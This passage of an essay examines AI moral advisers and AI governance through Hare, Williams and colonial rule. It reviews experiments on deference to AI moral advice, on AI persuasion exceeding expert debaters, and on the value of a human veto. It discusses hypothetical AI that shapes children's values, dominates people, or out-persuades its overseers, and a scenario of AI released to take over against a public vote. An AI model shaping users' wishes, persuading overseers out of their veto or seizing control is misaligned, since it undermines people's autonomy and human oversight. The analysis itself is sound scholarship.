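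Rost thinks better institutions could repair two of the failures, limits and resilience, but the other two would need new political theory. One is that citizens could not understand the reasons for the decisions. The other is domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. On this view, a superintelligent governor that was always kind would still dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

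He also finds that the safeguards on a superintelligent institution would fail together. A court may catch what a parliament misses in an ordinary institution, but here every safeguard would depend on the same human ability to tell when something has gone wrong. The care home has a small version of this problem. If a carer complains about the four o'clock rule, her manager cannot assess the records either and may simply ask the system again, so the carer has no real appeal even though the home has a complaints procedure.

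For some decisions, a sound rule and a working appeal may not be enough. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when somebody's life or liberty is at stake, a non-human decision can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it is correct, because respect for the person's dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. The four o'clock rule is probably too minor for this requirement to apply, but locking Elena's father in his room at night would not be. If the argument is right, a manager who approved the lock without being able to judge whether Elena's father needed it would hardly meet the requirement.

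The carers are not a subject class, because they follow the system's rules only at work and can argue about promises and lies at home like anybody else. Her father's position is closer to that of a colonial subject, because he cannot go home. Everyone would be in a similar position if such unexplained rules came to cover most of life.

### A system that brings people up

Elena's daughter Mina is four. An AI companion at her nursery reads to her, settles her quarrels and praises her when she admits she did something wrong. Its designers chose the feelings about lying that it should instil, using the system's own calculations of which feelings will do the most good when these children are adults. If this works, Mina will grow up unable to lie without feeling repugnance, as Hare wanted, and she will regard this feeling as her own.

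In Hare's 1976 essay, an archangel who brings up children teaches them some critical thinking because he will not always be with them. An AI system could be with Mina all her life, and then with her children, so Hare's stated reason for teaching her to think critically would no longer apply.

There might be other reasons to teach her. Hare counted people's desires, so if Mina wanted to think for herself, that would count in favour of letting her. But a system that shapes her character also shapes what she wants. If it made her content to follow, Hare's theory would give much less reason to object.

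This arrangement can have all the features of colonial rule. Concealment might be unnecessary, because it might never occur to Mina to ask where her conscience came from. She would judge the system by standards it had given her, whereas Indians under the East India Company could judge the Company by standards they had learned from their own families and traditions. She could not learn better standards from her friends either if the same companion had brought them up.

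Letting a machine help raise a child doesn't by itself lead to any of this. The companion could teach Mina to question its advice, and her parents could read and change what it teaches. Different nurseries could also use systems that disagree with one another. As with a child raised by human parents alone, the test is whether she can act on a conclusion that those who raised her would dislike.

### The case for guidance

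An AI system can have far more time and information than Elena, two things Hare thought people lacked. Elena may also favour the comforting lie partly because she is tired and wants a quiet evening, an interest the AI does not share. If its advice leads to fewer mistakes, her father benefits, and a utilitarian needs a strong reason to deny him that benefit.

The Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator*, an essay on moral judgement and AI, considers the argument that if moral expertise exists, it would be immoral not to use it. A companion essay, *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, sets out a bolder version. People eat and drink too much and fall in and out of love. If they were more satisfied with their lives when an algorithm helped them choose, their preference for autonomy would itself be a bias on a utilitarian view.

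This argument is persuasive about Elena's adviser but much less so about Mina's companion. Elena had wishes of her own before she consulted the adviser, and she can say whether it helped her meet them. Mina's satisfaction would be little evidence that the companion had helped her, because the companion helped form the wishes it later satisfied.

*The Artificial Spectator* also gives Adam Smith's reason for treating moral judgement differently from engineering or forecasting, which is that moral judgement requires imaginative work. Hare would have agreed, since critical thinking involves imagining oneself in everybody else's position. An adviser can help Elena do this by describing what the evening is like for her father. If she asks only for the verdict, she may do the right thing without picturing his evening at all.

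People already defer to doctors and lawyers, and we don't call a patient a prole for taking a tablet without understanding its chemistry. The doctor knows more about how to make her well, but the patient decides whether the side effects are worth it, and the doctor takes the same tablets when he is ill. A moral adviser goes further than a doctor if it also settles how much the side effects matter. A utilitarian can reply that most moral mistakes are about facts, such as what will comfort a confused old man. That is a good argument for deferring to the adviser about those facts.

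An AI system is also easier to test than a person. Nadia, who had to judge when to break a confidence at work, would have needed about 140 suitable cases to show she was reliable. Testers can put thousands of cases to an AI system in a day, but somebody has to know the right answers. If the testers mark its answers by their own moral judgement, a system that reasoned better than they did would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Such a test can show that a system reasons about as well as good human judges, but hardly that it reasons better.

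Finally, people could keep the power to overrule the system. In Nadia's office, giving her colleague Tom a veto improved the results, although he was the worse judge. With a very good system, his veto would make the results worse. Suppose the system spotted 90 per cent of the cases in which someone should break a confidence, and wrongly recommended doing so in only one in 1,000 of the others. On the same invented figures, it would gain 0.43 units per case by itself but only 0.36 with Tom's veto, because he would block far more good advice than bad.

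These figures assume that the system has the right aims. If it had the wrong ones and recommended speaking every time, it would lose 18.5 units per case by itself and only 1.5 with the veto. The veto therefore loses 0.07 units per case if the aims are right and saves 17 if they are wrong, so Tom should keep it unless the chance that they are wrong is less than about 0.4 per cent. This gives a utilitarian a reason to let less able people overrule a more able system, but only while there is some doubt about its aims. The argument also assumes that the system cannot persuade Tom to agree with it.

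### Williams's benevolent visitors

Near the end of his life, Williams imagined beings who might play the part of an AI critical reasoner, though he never discussed such an AI. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death, he asks whether our special concern for human beings is a prejudice like racism. He had raised the question at Princeton, and The Daily Princetonian took it up in *finding humanity in movie aliens* in October 2002.

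Much of the essay is about the ideal observer, who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Some utilitarians want people to follow this observer's outlook. Williams thought that taking on all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who let it guide their actions would annihilate the planet if they could.

Peter Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied that Williams's objection applies only to a utilitarian who counts suffering and ignores happiness, which Singer had never done. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that an observer anything like us would find little consolation in also feeling the world's pleasures. But an AI system might weigh suffering without feeling any of it. Williams's nightmare is therefore a better objection to asking people to imitate the ideal observer than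 to building a machine to do the observer's work.

Williams's other objection does apply to machines. He thought it "a total illusion" that something outside human life could justify approving some parts of it and condemning others. Even concern for animals, he pointed out, is a humane disposition that people extend from within human life. If a company claimed that its system had discovered what matters absolutely, Williams would have denied that anything matters absolutely.

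Elena's adviser does not need such a claim. AI systems of this sort learn largely from what people have written, and the adviser's reasons concern grief and honesty, which Elena already cares about. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes from the College of Charleston, argues against Williams that people who deny that humans matter more than animals are also judging from a human point of view, so they need no cosmic one. Likewise, an AI system can criticise human habits by human standards.

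At the end of the essay, Williams imagines reasonable, extremely benevolent visitors from another planet who have more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural autonomy is destabilising, so they will painlessly rid people of their prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of their cultural peculiarities.

Williams compared this with a human group defending its identity against another that wants to dominate or assimilate it, which is close to the colonial case. He expected people to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. He accepted that giving in might be sensible if the visitors were too strong, but asked whether anyone should join them on principle. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, which he considered an ethical idea people already have.

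Williams then supposed that the visitors might conclude that human prejudices were incurable and that this part of the universe would never improve until they had removed us. The collaborators might have to agree, because by their own standards any reluctance could be one more selfish prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

Singer answered that he would be on the side that does what is right, even if that meant the end of humanity. Savulescu thought people could resist out of self-interest, but Grau points out that this abandons the moral question. Grau also notes that Savulescu said little about the painless reforms, although Williams regarded them as a hard case.

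Those reforms would do to adults what the nursery companion does to Mina. Elena can object to them without appealing to her species, even if the visitors lie to nobody and are right that people would be happier and more peaceful. The visitors alone would decide which of her traits were prejudices, and her agreement afterwards would prove nothing, because they would have produced it. Singer's answer doesn't help her much. She may be willing to join the side that does what is right, but if she cannot follow the visitors' reasoning, she has only their word that they are on that side.

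### Where the comparison with a colony breaks down

Colonial rulers had their own interests. The East India Company wanted revenue, and its officials wanted careers. An AI system needs neither, so it might govern more impartially than any human elite. Inoue uses Aristotle's distinction between rulers who serve the common good and rulers who serve themselves. Inoue classes the rule of a single dominant AI system as that of a philosopher king if developers manage to give it aims that fit human welfare, and as tyranny if they fail.

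People might not know what an AI system guiding them aims at, and in that case they wouldn't know what would make it stop. A greedy colonial governor was at least predictable, and his subjects could bribe him, bargain with him or threaten his profits.

The people who own and design the system would have interests of their own. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that it matters who controls those who control the AI. He explores an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which AI concentrates wealth and breaks democratic institutions. The closest precedent he finds is what colonialism did to indigenous societies, with a human elite made powerful by AI in the role of the colonisers.

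AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary giving one writer's opinion, claims that many people who develop AI are utilitarian or lean that way, and that their beliefs are far from typical of the public. If this is correct, Williams's phrase might fit some AI companies better than their systems. The elite would be the people who chose the system's aims, and everyone else would receive the rules presented as advice from an impartial machine.

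Governors also shared human needs with their subjects. The interpreter in Hare's prison camp had some chance of moving the commander because the commander had a body and could imagine being ill. Nobody can be sure that a similar appeal would work on an AI system. But a system can take in what millions of people say about their lives, whereas James Mill never visited India. Although it has never borne people's burdens, it might predict them better than he did.

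The last difference is how long the arrangement might last. The British were in no hurry to complete the preparation for self-government that John Stuart Mill had in mind, but Indians were always capable of learning to govern, and they eventually took over the government. If AI systems remain far more capable than people, the people they guide may never be able to take over the critical thinking.

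Williams observed that oppressed groups come of age when they speak for themselves, but that other animals never will, so human beings "will always act as their trustees". People guided by an AI critical reasoner could be in a similar position to the animals, although they could ask for a justification and might not understand the answer.

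## Evidence on how people take moral guidance from AI

Elena stays in charge of how she treats her father only if she judges her AI adviser's suggestions for herself. Since late 2022, researchers have run experiments to test whether people do this. Most of these experiments ask people online about invented dilemmas, so the participants aren't deciding how to treat someone in their own lives.

### Following advice without noticing

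Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of its answers, along with a story about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, a switch can send the trolley down a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

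In both versions, people who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than people who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. It made little difference whether people thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor".

Afterwards, 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Many may have been right, since the advice must often have agreed with what they already thought. But people's answers about what they would have thought without the advice also depended on which advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups that read different advice should have started with similar opinions and, if they could discount the advice, given similar answers. The results cover only the 767 people who could correctly say who had advised them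 and what the advice was, and dropping the rest may have made the groups less alike.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much like an expert's. It did not shift every decision, and those based on negative emotions were particularly resistant.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas, closer to Hare's picnic than to pushing a stranger off a bridge. In one of them, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 for it online. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a short argument for each choice. The researchers told some of the 189 participants that the advice came from GPT-4o, and others that it came from Frederick Shields,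 who had a PhD in philosophy. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than GPT-4o but were no more inclined to follow his advice.

In a second study, 490 people first asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version, for example, told someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three varieties of potted plant. The chatbot then gave everyone the same sensible-sounding advice about the laptop or a used car. People who had used the useless version trusted it much less, but there was no sign that its advice influenced them less.

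This is awkward for anyone who hopes that people will judge an AI system by its track record, as the carers would have to do with the four o'clock rule. The participants had seen the chatbot's track record and remembered it well enough to rate the chatbot lower, but apparently did not use it when they made up their minds. Perhaps they didn't need it because the argument itself convinced them.

### Whether people weigh the reasons

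Landes and colleagues tested that possibility in a third study, with 663 people. AdviceAI recommended the selfish choice to all of them. One group also read GPT-4o's reasons for the recommendation. A second group read only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third group read absurd reasons, such as the claim that fortune-telling squirrels predict great things for anyone who sells at the higher price.

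The proper reasons worked no better than giving none. Across those two groups, the average answer moved about 8 points towards the selfish choice. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough". Krügel's group found something similar in *Justification optional*, a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them. The same was true when the advice supposedly came from a human.

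The conclusion may be too pessimistic. The neutral restatement reminded people that the uncle would pay $200 and a stranger $300, which is the main reason to sell to the stranger. A reader could have changed her mind for that reason without any help from GPT-4o. Trolley cases are similar, since anyone can see that five lives are more than one. The experiments are good evidence that polished arguments add little to a recommendation, but weaker evidence that people stop thinking when they receive a recommendation.

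Even a reader who weighs every reason may learn little about how the system reached its advice. GPT-4o argued for whichever side Landes and colleagues asked it to support, so its appeals to trust and integrity had nothing to do with why it recommended keeping the promise. Krügel and colleagues got fluent arguments for opposite answers without requesting either. If a system will defend both answers to essentially the same question, its arguments cannot explain why it gave one of them.

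Elena can still use such arguments as a list of things to consider, and she could learn more about the adviser by changing the facts. If the adviser says she should avoid telling her father the truth because he will have forgotten it by morning, she can ask again and say that he will remember. If the recommendation stays the same, his forgetting was probably not the reason for it.

A developer can promise that its system will be honest, give its reasons and encourage people to think for themselves. Researchers could use Elena's method on a large scale to check whether those reasons are honest. The promise to encourage independent thought is harder to keep because it depends on the user, who might read only the first line of even a faultless explanation.

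### Trust, ratings and good judgement

People often say they do not want moral advice from a machine, but many change their minds when they see some. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used readers' letters to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In their main experiment, with 642 people, 72.6 per cent of choices favoured a human expert over an AI when people had seen only the letter. The figure was 53.2 per cent among people who read replies by Appiah and GPT-4 with the names attached, and 46.3 per cent among those who read them without the names.

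Part of the first drop may come from the wording of the questions. The researchers asked the first group whom they would rather consult, and asked the others which of two replies was more useful. A person can find the machine's reply more useful and still want to talk to a human.

In a pilot study, Meincke and colleagues also asked MBA students and a small panel of academics and clergy. Overall, people rated the two sources about equally useful, and chose GPT-4's reply 57 per cent of the time when they had to pick one. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but the panel was too small to rule out chance.

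*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger result with GPT-4o. According to Scientific American, 900 people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that the comparison covered 50 dilemmas and found no significant difference in nuance. Meincke and colleagues note that some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training ended, which could have given the model an unfair advantage. To avoid this problem with GPT-4 in their own study, they used only letters published after March 2023.

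The ratings in Dillion and colleagues' study show what readers thought of the advice, as the word "perceived" in its title indicates. Readers like advice that reaches the conclusion they favour. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, people rated the quality of the generous advice at 79 out of 100 on average and the selfish advice at 39, although the same model had written both.

People may also rate AI moral guidance highly because it is well written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral judgements from GPT-4 and from undergraduates without knowing the source of each, and they rated GPT-4's more highly. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes this result to GPT-4's style.

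So an adviser can persuade people without being trusted, and being persuasive or trusted doesn't mean it judges well. None of these experiments measured whether the AI's advice was right.

### Whether the overseer can resist

In Nadia's office, Tom's veto over an AI system was worth keeping as long as the system could not persuade him to change his mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) give reason to doubt that he could resist. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, using models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

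In the first three experiments, an AI or a human tried to change people's opinions on British policy questions. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by about 8, even though they had chosen the questions and done about eight hours of paid research. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p, and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

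The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the speaker had "lied or made things up".

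This suggests that limiting the system to short, slow messages would be an easy way to give Tom some protection. He still would not be safe, because even under those limits the AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and few offices would give such a debater free access to the person who is supposed to overrule him.

Tom's position also differs from that of the participants, who were discussing public policy with a system that the researchers had told to persuade them. Tom would be judging a case about people he knows, and he could check some of the claims with Nadia. An adviser that sets out considerations on both sides might also change his view less, or change it for better reasons.

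### The outlook of the models and their makers

Myers and Everett found that people expect artificial moral advisers to be utilitarian. Tests of the models themselves have had mixed results. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put the two trolley dilemmas to two OpenAI models from 2024, 1,000 times each, and required a yes or no answer. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5 per cent of the time and never answered yes to pushing the stranger. The newer o1-mini, which OpenAI had built to reason for longer before answering, answered yes to the lever 99.2 per cent of the time and to the push 40.1 per cent of the time. It refused to answer about the push in a third of cases, and about 60 per cent of the answers it did give were yes.

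Pfeffer and colleagues wonder whether better reasoning makes a model more utilitarian, perhaps because it can handle sums more easily than rights. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, a broader test using dilemmas about self-driving cars, also found that o1-mini had an extreme preference for saving the larger group. But the full-sized o1, from the same family of reasoning models, behaved much like GPT-4o, whose preference was close to that of humans. The extreme preference may therefore be particular to o1-mini rather than a result of better reasoning.

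*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently favoured doing nothing over acting, and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". No utilitarian would defend this bias, because utilitarians judge a choice by its results, regardless of whether making it means answering "yes" or "no".

All these models are old, and a handful of dilemmas cannot establish which moral theory a model follows, if any. But the change from GPT-4o to o1-mini would matter even if neither was utilitarian, because a model that gives the same answer 99 times in 100 pushes nearly all its users in the same direction. When ChatGPT contradicts itself, it pushes some users one way and some the other, so their mistakes partly cancel out.

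The AI Frontiers commentary of September 2026 argues that the danger comes from the people who build the models. Its claim that utilitarians are over-represented at AI companies rests on thin evidence. It cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior. It also lists personal ties between senior staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. Much of the remaining evidence consists of quotations, mostly from people who do not work at these companies.

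None of this is a survey of what the staff believe. Critch's figure is one man's estimate, and it is about extinction, which most utilitarians since Bentham have not wanted. People can join a movement for doing good without thinking that only welfare matters, and a person's choice of spouse is poor evidence of their moral theory. The commentary accepts that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It does not test whether the staff's outlook has influenced the models, and Pfeffer and colleagues, who raise the same question about developers, could not answer it from their data.

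The commentary's passage most relevant to Williams's charge concerns Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. The commentary then describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in control and utilitarians still release AI systems capable of taking over. This is close to the utilitarian government that Williams imagined in 1973. The scenario is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that anyone plans it.

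The commentary proposes that the American government block utilitarian influence at AI companies once AI can do more of the development work itself. Until then, it recommends that AI systems follow something closer to common sense, such as "Eigenism", the theory that people should care more for those they are more closely connected to. Many people would find that outlook more agreeable. But somebody would still be choosing it on the public's behalf, and the main improvement would be that voters can remove a government.

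### Habits over years

Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of their participants five to ten months later. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect of one conversation about a public issue evidently fades. That may not be true of repeated conversations, and Elena, whose father asks about his wife every evening, may consult her adviser every week.

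Repeated advice could change how she thinks as well as her opinions. Critical thinking, like most skills, presumably needs practice. Landes and colleagues worry that deference to AI will stunt people's moral understanding, but their experiments measured answers to a laptop problem in a single session, which is too short for anyone's understanding to decline.

To find out, researchers would have to follow people for years. They could give half of a large group of volunteers an AI moral adviser, take it away after three years, and then present everyone with new dilemmas. They could record what each person noticed without help instead of counting correct answers, because people disagree about which answers are correct. One dilemma might involve a father who keeps asking for his dead wife. The researchers would record whether a volunteer saw only a choice between lying to him and hurting him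 with the truth, or also thought of asking him what his wife was like.

The comparison needs a second group that goes without such advice for three years, which may be hard to find. It would be even harder with children like Mina, who had no habits of moral thinking before the companion arrived.
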